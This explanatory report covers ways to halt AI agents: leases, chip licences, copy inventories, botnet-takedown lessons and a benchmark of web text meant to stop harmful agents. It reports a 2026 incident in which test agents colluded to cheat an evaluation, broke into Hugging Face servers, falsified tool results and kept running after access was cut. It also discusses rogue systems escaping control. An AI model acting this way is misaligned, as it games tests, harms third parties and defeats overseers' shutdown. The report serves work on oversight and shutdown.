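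Chrome had meanwhile switched to a push system, in which Google compiled a list of important revocations and sent it to browsers through Chrome's update system. This is harder to defeat, because an attacker has to block every update from the time of the revocation onwards, rather than one check at the moment of the attack. But Google kept the list small so that browsers could download it easily, and Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35 per cent of revocations.

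Liu and colleagues argued that browsers should fail closed, which would warn users properly and put pressure on issuers with unreliable servers. They thought issuers could handle the load by spreading copies of the status information across many machines. The industry has instead moved towards certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47, in steps ending in March 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. One of the forum's arguments was that revocation needs several parties to act correctly, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

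The change is still at an early stage. The first step, a limit of 200 days, took effect in March 2026, as *Shorter certificates are coming* had set out. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, began offering everyone 160-hour certificates in January 2026. McPherrin (2026) wrote in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that these were optional because not everyone had automated renewal. In July 2026 the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

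Even 160 hours would be far too long for an agent that can act every few seconds, but the precedent is useful because it shows the pressure that operators of agents will face. Browser makers chose a safety check that fails silently over one that occasionally breaks things. Short leases became practical only as renewal became automatic, and automating renewal should be easier for agents because software already runs them.

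The seat-belt argument is weaker when nobody is blocking the stop order. If a bad update makes a million copies delete files, for example, a check that fails open will still stop nearly all of them. ImperialViolet makes a similar exception for programs that arrive by email, where the attacker usually can't interfere with the victim's check. But if an intruder has taken over some copies and their network connections, the copies that the order can't reach are likely to be those ones rather than a random 1 per cent.

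### Licences built into the chips

A lease in the harness doesn't work once someone has removed it, and a developer can't put one on copies of an open-weight model that strangers are running. But all of those copies need chips, and in 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed building an operating licence into AI chips, so that a chip would stop working without valid authorisation. Axios reports that the technology existed in some form, but the think tank said it would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round it. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree that all such chips should have it.

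Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a detailed design. He chose a lease over an off signal because there is no reliable way to send a signal to a chip that may be in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. A licence would pass through four steps:

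1. A security block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

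The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them on each chip without damaging the surrounding circuits.

Petrie's allowance is measured in operations instead of seconds, so the design doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but the lease has no fixed end date. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed could make a one-day allowance last ten days. This may not matter much to someone who wants to limit large-scale computing, but it does matter to someone who wants an agent to have stopped by a particular time.

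The licences would also be slow to stop a fleet, because Petrie suggests making them last for days so that a broken connection to the authoriser doesn't shut down a data centre. The million-copy fleet would take 8.6 billion actions in a day. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a much faster version to Hall, in which data-centre chips would need a message from the authorities every minute. This would stop a fleet quickly, but it would also stop any chip that missed its message, whatever work it was doing, so someone would have to keep the signal running to all the world's data centres with almost no interruption.

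In either version, a chip without a licence stops running every model, including those of unrelated companies. Petrie leaves licences that cover only particular model weights to future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler scheme from RAND that slows chips instead of stopping them. A chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If the million-copy fleet slowed in proportion, it would still take about 1,000 actions a second, as many as the 10,000 copies that polling failed to reach.

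Nobody can use any of this in an emergency today. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and repeats the 2024 proposal's estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years and that the chips would then need another four years to become widespread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise gives chip-level mechanisms its lowest readiness rating. Petrie acknowledges that leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and that a flaw in the security blocks could disable chips in legitimate use. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected to prevent leaks.

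Ansari sees the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many governments will refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power can disable by withholding licences. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. The authoriser's keys are another weak point. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again, and anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. A misaligned AI might also gain control of the off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems, a danger that Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question.

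Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness rating to data-centre controls, including switches that cut off the chips. If the authorities know where a fleet is running and can enter the building or compel the owner to act, they don't need licences inside the chips. The licences would be most valuable for chips that have gone missing or whose owners refuse to cooperate, provided the manufacturer built the mechanism in before selling them.

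## Finding every copy and confirming that it stopped

A stop order reaches only the copies connected to a controller, and a lease stops only the copies built to need one. Any copy the operator overlooks will keep working after everyone believes the halt is complete.

Copies go missing for ordinary reasons. An engineer starts a test version on a spare server and then moves to another project. A research team trains a new model from the old one, and it runs under a new name while keeping much of the old behaviour. Training also produces snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and someone may still be sending a few requests a day to an old one. When customers run the harness, the provider sees requests from an account but may not know how many agents are sending them.

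In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last known version of one family of research models, although the company ran every copy itself.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them began cooperating to cheat on the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release,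 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July the attacking agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July without knowing whose they were. It revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, the company still could not say whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. A defender can cut off any agent's access this way because the defender owns the servers and credentials.

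Cutting off access didn't stop the copies. METR found that some agents were still running when their keys stopped working, and that one of them attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait. OpenAI's tests continued, and agents in them were attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

### How OpenAI shut the models down

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates of the shutdown:

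| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Received a security alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs and found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Had reports that every workload using the research model's family had stopped, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the research model and for models derived from it |
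| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic |

The ExploitGym test was much easier to stop than the models. OpenAI could block the test as a single named item, and did so within about a day of the alert. The model family was in use for several purposes at once, so blocking the test left other copies running.

OpenAI doesn't explain what it still had to stop on 25 July if every workload had already ended by 23 July. The earlier reports may not have covered derived models, or some may have been wrong. An operator who relies on each team to report its own copies will miss any copy that no team considers its own.

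In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. It found the extra checkpoint the next day. The statement wasn't necessarily false, because it was about one model and the checkpoint may have been a closely related model. But most readers would probably have assumed that nothing similar was still running.

These were favourable conditions for a complete halt, because OpenAI controlled the inference, the harness and the weights, and only a small number of its staff used the research model. A provider with thousands of customers would have far more places to look and less access to them. The last version OpenAI found was little used, which is unsurprising because people tend to notice copies through their bills, logs and errors. A little-used copy has the same flaws as a heavily used one, and it may get a new task at any time.

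### What an inventory has to record

*AICID* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, sets out a minimum record for each agent, containing an identifier, the agent's name and type, the base model and its version, the human operator, and references to the agent's published work. Most of these fields would be useful in a halt. Responders could use the model version to judge whether a fault is likely to affect the agent, and the operator's name to know whom to call.

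So that someone can stop the invoice agent, its record should also show which server it runs on, who can stop it there, which bank and ledger credentials it holds, and when it last made contact. The record should list everything the agent has started or delegated, as Lu proposes. The sub-agent and the standby copy need their own records.

The models need an inventory as well. If the record for each set of weights lists the weights it came from, an investigator can start with the faulty model and follow the records to every checkpoint and model derived from it. The records form a tree like the one for derived credentials, except that stopping a parent model doesn't automatically stop its descendants.

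A model's lineage is harder to trace when it learns from another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. The new model may acquire the old one's bad behavior without sharing any of its weights. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model might eventually have influenced the company's products this way, for example by generating training data. An operator should decide before an emergency whether a halt covers such models, because including them could mean stopping a product that millions of people use.

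A list that people update by hand will soon be out of date. It is safer to require registration, so that the servers won't load unregistered weights and the credential system won't issue keys to unregistered agents. Leases also help, because they expire even for copies that everyone has forgotten. The inventory then has to account only for copies that can run without a lease, such as an old test version built before the company adopted leases.

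### Identifiers that outsiders can read

Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not which model they ran on. OpenAI could have looked up the model, but it didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers that could help connect what the two companies knew. Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, which anyone dealing with that instance could use to look up information about it.

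Chan compares this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also give information about other 747s. A bank that saw an agent make suspicious payments could report that exact copy to its provider, which could then look for others running the same version. After a halt, the bank could refuse payments from any agent whose identifier showed the withdrawn version. This would block payments through that bank by copies the provider had failed to stop. Chan considers identifiers most justified where AI systems could have a large impact, such as when they make financial transactions or contact people.

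*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Chan works, treats identification as part of a broader set of shared systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to particular agents and users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. The paper compares these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. The comparison suggests a difficulty, because an identifier helps a bank only if many providers and customers adopt the same system.

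An agent that is breaking into a server is unlikely to present its identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents that haven't registered anywhere. An outsider puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, into something the agent will read. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the harness normally sends that text to the provider in its next request. The provider can then search its records for the marker and find the account responsible. This works even when a customer runs the harness.

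The simplest canaries are unusual strings of words. In tests on real agents, the provider could detect these almost perfectly when owners didn't try to hide them. To catch owners who do, the paper proposes canaries carried by the meaning of a passage, which survive paraphrasing. Filtering or rewriting the text to remove them also makes the agent worse at its task.

Hugging Face would still have had to ask each plausible provider to search, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' traffic. The method finds nothing if the agent runs on downloaded weights. It also identifies only the account whose agent read the marker, so the provider would need its inventory to find the other copies with the same fault.

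### Checking from outside that the copies have stopped

After ordering a halt, an operator could ask each harness whether its copy has stopped. The answer is useful but weak evidence, because a harness can correctly report that one process has ended while another service is restarting it. An agent's own account may be unreliable too. METR found that agents had falsified some tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, although every case was a small and obvious test. Stronger evidence comes from the model, chips and access to other systems that a working copy can't easily do without.

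A provider can count the requests that each version of the model answers, which should fall to zero and stay there. It should also keep counting the requests it refuses. If the invoice agent's harness retries every minute, someone still needs to shut the harness down, and the provider can warn the customer.

Compute use can reveal copies that do not show up in traffic figures. The operator compares what is running on each chip with the list of jobs that should be there, so a job under an old or misleading name will still stand out. Weights loaded onto a chip take up memory even when no requests arrive, so this check is especially useful for finding a little-used checkpoint, provided the checkpoint runs on the operator's own hardware.

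Monitoring credential use reveals programs that the other two checks miss. When the program scheduled for nine in the morning tries to log in, the bank will record the attempt, even if the company has already revoked the credential. The company has to keep watching the bank's log, because a program that runs once a month could take a month to appear. Someone who checked the log for only an hour after the halt would see nothing and might conclude that everything had stopped.

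A sudden drop in activity doesn't prove that a halt worked, or even that anyone ordered one. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents that had been cooperating in OpenAI's tests stopped at the same time, and by early that day all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents continued the intrusion into the next day.

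The METR investigation also suggests a way to estimate how much an inventory has missed. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for agents that had used their main shared channel produced 1,196. Together the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the second search had missed roughly 100 from the first. The investigators then tried to trace a random sample of 100 agent messages to agents in their data. They concluded that the agents they knew about had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

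An operator could check a fleet for unlisted copies by sampling recent actions from the records of banks and other outside systems, then tracing each action to a copy in the inventory. If unlisted copies account for a share p of all actions, the chance that n randomly chosen actions all come from listed copies is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p of about 3/n. So if the operator traces all of 100 randomly sampled actions to listed copies, it can be 95 per cent confident that unlisted copies account for no more than about 3 per cent of actions.

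That limit applies to the share of actions, not the share of copies. If a forgotten checkpoint produces one action in 10,000, a sample of 100 actions has only about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Sampling works well for revealing a large gap in an inventory, but the operator needs the compute check to find the copies that act least often.

### Clearing what the copies leave behind

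Material left behind by stopped copies can still help other agents. On 19 July, in a separate test at OpenAI, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. Stopping every copy of the first model beforehand would not have prevented this, because the later agents needed only that material.

A halt therefore has to include a search for accounts, files, credentials and running programs that the copies created. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had made, ended six of the models' workloads and disabled 311 repositories the models had been using. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected parts of its research systems. The search took longer outside OpenAI's own network. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that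 its agents had used during the incident, and it was still notifying the services' owners.

Deleting everything immediately would have destroyed evidence. The agents had stored files in an account on another company's storage service, and OpenAI preserved those files while arranging to remove the public copies. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had come across the same storage account in its investigation. The files helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

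Revoking a credential doesn't destroy evidence, so responders can do it first. They can then copy the files and logs before deleting anything. The copy should be stored somewhere the agents have never had access to. OpenAI copied the agents' shared messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule this out.

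Some of what agents leave behind may be in the model itself. On 5 July, two weeks before the main shutdown, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt service no longer contained what the agents had left there. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were cooperating without permission and reaching the internet again. Their model had gone through training while earlier agents were doing the same things, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar behaviour, which cleaning the servers couldn't remove.

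That is one reason to lock down the weights as well as stopping the copies. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This preserved the weights as evidence and made it harder for anyone to start another copy. But it also meant that METR could not question the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, so the investigators had to rely mainly on transcripts and messages. A company could avoid this by letting a few investigators run the model in a sealed environment, but it would need to be confident that the environment was secure.

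### Tools for halting by workload, agent or task

OpenAI said in August that it was developing company-wide tools to find and halt tests by type of workload, type of agent or task. It was also working on a system that would end a test if staff didn't respond to an alert. This would supplement a rule that staff should pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. OpenAI's eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

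Which copies keep running depends on whether the halt is by task, agent or workload type. Halting by task would stop everything running ExploitGym, as OpenAI did on 19 and 20 July, but the same model could continue with other work. Halting by agent could stop that model's agents on every test, but a different model could still use what they had left behind. Halting by workload type could stop all cybersecurity tests, including many where nothing had gone wrong.

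OpenAI describes the tools as covering tests. The July shutdown also had to reach training runs, other uses of the models and a checkpoint that hardly anyone was using. To find that checkpoint, responders would have needed to search by the model's ancestry. OpenAI doesn't list ancestry as a category, although "agent type" might include it. Any such search also depends on accurate labels, so the tool can miss a mislabeled workload, just as an inventory can miss a forgotten copy.

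An operator can test for this before an emergency. One team could start 20 harmless copies in different parts of the company, some under old names or from derived models, without telling the people who run the halt. If a drill stops only 17, the operator will know that its tool misses some kinds of copy and can find out why.

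## Stopping copies the operator does not control: lessons from botnets

A company can search its own servers for forgotten copies of an agent, but not the computers of strangers who have downloaded an open-weight model. Police and security researchers have faced a similar difficulty with botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The people trying to stop a botnet don't own the infected computers and have no list of them.

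### Four ways to take down a botnet

The infected computers, or bots, commonly take their orders from a command-and-control server, which they find by looking up a domain name. Defenders have four main ways to interfere:

- They can seize the server. The bots get no more orders, but they may keep running.
- They can take over the domain name and point it at a sinkhole, a server of their own. The bots then report to the defenders, who can see the machines' internet addresses and have the owners warned.
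- They can tell the bots to stop or to uninstall themselves, if the bots accept commands from whoever answers at that address.
- In a peer-to-peer botnet, where bots pass orders to one another, they can corrupt the list of contacts that each bot keeps. This can split the network into pieces or leave every bot in touch only with the defenders.

### Coreflood: a stop command under court order

The Coreflood botnet recorded keystrokes so that its operators could get into victims' bank accounts. It had infected more than two million computers in nearly a decade, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. In April 2011 the government seized five command-and-control servers and 29 domain names.

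Those seizures would not have stopped the software. Coreflood regularly checked its server for commands, but it failed open, meaning that it kept running and collecting data if the server didn't respond. The government therefore asked a federal court in Connecticut for permission to respond to the bots itself. The court allowed this in a temporary restraining order, issued in a civil suit the government had filed against 13 unnamed defendants for fraud and illegal interception. Whenever an infected computer in the United States checked for commands, a substitute server sent Coreflood a command to stop. Owners could opt out of having it stopped on their computers.

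This worked because Coreflood was an old botnet that didn't check whether commands really came from its controllers. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that many newer botnets do. Sophos suggested that a company could clean its own network the same way, by redirecting Coreflood's traffic and using the botnet's built-in uninstall command.

The stop lasted only until someone restarted the computer. Coreflood then ran again, contacted the substitute server and received the command again. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that between 13 and 22 April the number of daily requests from infected computers fell by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and by more than 75 per cent abroad, where the US government sent no stop commands.

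The foreign figure suggests that the stop command caused only part of the decline. Without its servers, Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could release tools that recognised its latest version. The command mainly gave victims time. One hospital network found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected, and its staff could investigate and repair them without also having to stop an ongoing data theft.

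Nobody knew how many computers were involved. The government could count requests, but a computer that restarted three times in a day might send three, and one that stayed off sent none. The government could have identified each machine only by receiving information from the victims' computers, which it had chosen not to do.

The court extended the order with a preliminary injunction, according to the US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction*. The government began removing the software, but only with the owner's written consent. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm. That was a small share of a botnet of hundreds of thousands of machines.

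The FBI then asked to turn off the substitute server, because the decline had levelled off and watching the server closely took a lot of staff time. It told the court that Coreflood would start running again on computers that were still infected. But the government kept the domain names, so the criminals could not reach those computers or collect what the software stole.

### GameOver Zeus: a network without a centre

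GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords, was much harder to take over. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, which helped with the takedown, the botnet's important commands carried digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The police didn't have the criminals' key, so they couldn't forge a stop command and had to take over the network's connections instead.

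In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues worked out what it would take to stop a peer-to-peer botnet. They modelled such a botnet as a graph, with a point for each machine and an arrow to each contact on its list, and tried small attacks on live botnets. Partitioning removes arrows until orders can no longer spread, but it also cuts off the defenders, who then can't try anything else or see which machines still need cleaning. Rossow and colleagues preferred sinkholing, which replaces the arrows with ones that lead to the defenders' machines.

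Two features of GameOver Zeus made the botnet difficult to take over. Bots automatically blocked any address that contacted them too often, which slowed anyone attacking the botnet. And a bot that had gone seven days without an update would try other sources, eventually including domain names from a list of 1,000 that changed every week. Rossow and colleagues concluded that a takeover would last only if defenders attacked the peer-to-peer network and got several domain registries to cooperate.

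The operation against the Gameover Zeus botnet began on 30 May 2014. A federal court in Pittsburgh issued civil and criminal orders that let the authorities redirect the bots to substitute servers, and partners in more than ten countries took part. Researchers estimated that the botnet contained 500,000 to 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

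The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reports that, after the takeover, all or nearly all the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. The criminals had therefore lost control of almost all the active copies, but the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31 per cent. If the original estimate was right, roughly 350,000 to 700,000 machines still had the software on them.

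On 10 July Dell SecureWorks saw spam emails spreading a new version. The new version had no peer-to-peer network and looked for a central server among 1,000 new domain names a day. Researchers sinkholed one of those names, and 177 infected machines contacted it within twelve hours. Defenders still controlled the old network, so the criminals had to start infecting computers again almost from scratch.

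Rossow and colleagues also found that the count of copies can depend heavily on how investigators look for them. Investigators can crawl the network, asking each known bot for its contacts and then asking those contacts for theirs, or they can place a fake bot in the network and wait for real ones to get in touch. For one version of a botnet called Sality, crawling found about 22,000 internet addresses in a day and the fake bot found about 912,000. Most of the machines were probably behind home routers or firewalls, which crawlers can't get through. That is a reason to look for stray copies of an agent in the records of the services they contact, rather than by scanning the internet.

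### WannaCry: a switch that had to stay on

WannaCry spread between computers by itself, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017 it hit hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, ran a sample and saw it trying to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered the name, as he had several thousand others in the previous year, because such names often let him track an infection.

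MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins's own account, explains why new WannaCry infections everywhere stopped doing damage. When WannaCry started on a computer, it tried to connect to the domain Hutchins had registered. It encrypted the files if the connection failed and shut down if it succeeded. Hutchins didn't know that registering the domain would stop the damage. For a while his team feared that it had set off the encryption, because an employee who had looked at the code reported that it had.

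Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers didn't intend to build a kill switch. Some systems for analysing malicious software answer every domain lookup, even for unregistered names, so a reply from an unregistered name would have been a sign that a researcher was probably analysing WannaCry.

An agent on a lease stops when it loses contact with its controller, whereas WannaCry stayed harmless only while it could reach its kill-switch domain. Anyone who could knock the domain offline could restart the damage, and several attackers tried. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes repeated floods of traffic, the first from the Mirai botnet. The company kept the domain running, with offers of backup from Cloudflare and Amazon. Some internet providers and firewall operators may also have blocked the domain because they associated it with WannaCry, which would have exposed the computers they were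 trying to protect.

Hutchins needed no court order, since anyone can register an unused domain name. Kryptos Logic estimates that the switch made 14 to 16 million infections harmless in about two weeks, but this counts many computers more than once because WannaCry kept reinfecting them. The number of machines affected in the hours before the registration is also uncertain. Kryptos Logic put it at a few hundred thousand in its blog post, but told Congress that 1 to 2 million systems may have been affected.

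The switch worked only on versions that checked that domain. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered a different domain, which a new sample was contacting about once a second. According to Kryptos Logic, later versions that checked other domains barely spread, partly because researchers registered those domains so quickly. Whoever made these versions could have removed the check altogether.

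The switch didn't repair the Windows flaw that had let WannaCry in. Kryptos Logic suspected that many people thought their computers were safe because nothing visible had happened to them. More than two years later, WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers, Mackenzie reported in *WannaCry Aftershock*.

### Uninstalling without asking, and taking over by accident of design

Later police operations relied less on each owner's consent. In 2021 investigators who had seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' software, used them to send its bots an uninstaller. Emotet was back before the end of the year. In 2023 the FBI removed Qakbot from infected computers by redirecting its bots to servers the FBI controlled, but new versions of Qakbot appeared within months. In an operation announced in January 2025, the FBI removed PlugX, a spying tool, from computers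 in the United States by using its built-in self-delete command. Courts authorised both FBI operations.

An uninstaller is more complete than a stop command because restarting the computer doesn't undo it. But it also changes a stranger's machine, and a mistake in it could damage every machine it reaches. Because the FBI was cautious with Coreflood, most of the infected computers never received an uninstall command.

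None of these channels originally belonged to the police, and criminals or researchers could have taken over some of them just as easily. In 2009 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara worked out which domain names a botnet called Torpig would contact next and registered them before its owners did. The bots accepted the researchers' server as their own and sent it the passwords they had stolen. The researchers lost control only when the owners updated the bots through a second channel. Anyone who controls the channel to a fleet effectively controls the fleet, so an agent's stop channel needs its own protection.

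### How well the comparison fits AI agents

An agent that uses a hosted model stops when the provider refuses inference, but a bot has everything it needs on the victim's computer. Botnets are therefore a better guide to removing what a hosted agent leaves behind than to stopping the agent itself. To clear a thousand customers' servers of programs like the invoice agent's payment run, a provider would need something like the FBI's uninstaller and consent forms.

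Botnet owners also fight back and may rebuild under a new name within weeks, while an agent's developer will normally want the halt to succeed. The developer can build a stop command into the harness before release and keep the key that signs it. The police had no such key for GameOver Zeus, so they had to go through domain registries and the bots' contact lists.

But computer owners are less likely to help remove an AI agent than a botnet. Hardly anyone wants to keep software that steals their passwords, so victims and antivirus companies did much of the work of removing Coreflood. People who run an agent usually want it, and some have built their business on it. If a developer offered them an uninstaller, many might refuse, especially if their own copy seemed to be working well. Courts let the government interfere with botnets because the operators were committing fraud. Deleting software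 that its users had obtained lawfully would be harder to justify, and what a government may order an AI developer to do is a separate question.

Even a cooperative developer has few ways to stop copies of an open-weights model. The copies have no command-and-control server to seize, no domain they must contact, and no list of other copies to corrupt. Some users may run the model in a harness that updates itself, and the harness's publisher could send a stop command through an update. The command would not reach users who had turned updates off or written their own harness.

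Cutting a copy off is also less useful when the copy can make its own decisions. Once the criminals lost control of GameOver Zeus, the infected machines could no longer send them stolen passwords. An agent running on downloaded weights does not need its developer, and it can still choose its next step after losing contact with the person who gave it a task. Defenders could accept several hundred thousand GameOver Zeus infections on machines that the criminals no longer controlled, but the same number of working agents would be a much more serious failure.

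Deleting copies one at a time doesn't solve this either, because a user can download the weights again from another site or restore them from a backup. Similarly, WannaCry kept reinfecting unpatched computers because the vulnerability that had let it in was still there.

### Emergency measures for copies that have spread

In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues consider an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. They first propose finding the hardware it runs on, for example through its internet address or with tools that recognise text written by AI. That may be easy if the copies are in a few data centres, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it could be "effectively impossible" if the copies have spread to personal computers or are using a botnet of their own.

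Defenders could find machines infected by botnets because the bots all contacted particular domains or one another. Even then, the authorities knew only roughly how many machines were infected. Copies of an open-weight agent needn't contact anything in common, so a sinkhole would have nothing to collect. However, a capable model needs far more memory and processing power than malicious software, which should limit the number of home computers that can run it.

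Barnett and colleagues also suggest making it harder for the system to spread. Cloud providers, online banks and freelancing websites could check their customers' identities or require proof that they are human. Security teams could look for vulnerabilities before a rogue system exploits them, and governments could run publicity campaigns urging people not to help it. These measures work without the developer's help. They don't stop a copy that is already running, but they could deprive it of money and extra computers.

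Barnett and colleagues list three possible last resorts, for further research, against a system that has already spread widely: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons that reach very large numbers of machines. They say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible.

A power cut would also stop hospitals and telephone networks in the area, and it wouldn't delete any copies. Coreflood ran again whenever someone turned an infected computer back on, and an agent could do the same if its harness starts with the machine. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the hardware would have a more lasting effect, but it would miss copies in other regions. Cyberweapons come closest to what the FBI did with its uninstallers. But the uninstallers relied on a command or update system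 that the botnet's creators had provided, and a rogue agent may have nothing equivalent.

Barnett and colleagues' final proposal is to put circuit breakers in systems such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread. This limits the damage even if nobody can find the copies. It is probably the most practical of their proposals for widely spread copies, because the organisations that run those systems can prepare the circuit breakers in advance.

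### Can a web page make an agent stop?

What an agent reads on the web can change what it does. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages, a technique called prompt injection. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a website's owner could use the same weakness to stop a harmful agent. The owner wouldn't need access to the model or the harness, or need to know who was running the agent.

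Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives agents harmful tasks on seven copies of websites built for testing. The eight kinds of task include harassment, collecting personal data and searching a site for security flaws. Each test places the text meant to stop the agent on the second page it visits, but the models refused too many of the plain requests before reaching that page. Lee and colleagues therefore used ten known ways of persuading a model to cooperate, writing 550 harmful requests in total.

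The tests used four kinds of text. The first three were a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer crime laws, and a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a different model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude on its own that its task is illegitimate. Lee and colleagues trained AutoGuard on models that were not in the final tests.

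An agent may refuse the task before it reaches the second page, and the text deserves no credit for that. The main measure therefore leaves those runs out:

conditional halt rate = K / (1 − R)

where K is the share of all runs in which the agent stops as soon as it meets the text, and R is the share in which it refuses before meeting it. If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 stop at the text, the conditional halt rate is 40/80, or 50 per cent.

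The average rate across all models and types of agent was 47.1 per cent for AutoGuard and 46.3 per cent for the direct command. The effect depended heavily on the model. Across the four texts, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.2 per cent and Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, only 8.9 per cent. The highest rate for any combination was 98.1 per cent, for AutoGuard with a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images of the page.

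The clearest evidence that the text itself makes a difference comes from Grok-4.3. With no text on the page, it completed 92.7 per cent of the harmful tasks. The direct command stopped its ordinary version in 89.4 per cent of the runs that reached it. The results for GPT-5.2 are harder to interpret, because it abandoned 62 per cent of the tasks even without the text. Some of the halts counted in the benchmark as effects of the text may be refusals that would have come a little later anyway.

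Lee and colleagues also gave 250 legitimate tasks to GPT-5.2 to test whether the texts interfered with harmless agents. With no text on the page, the model completed 78.7 per cent of the tasks.

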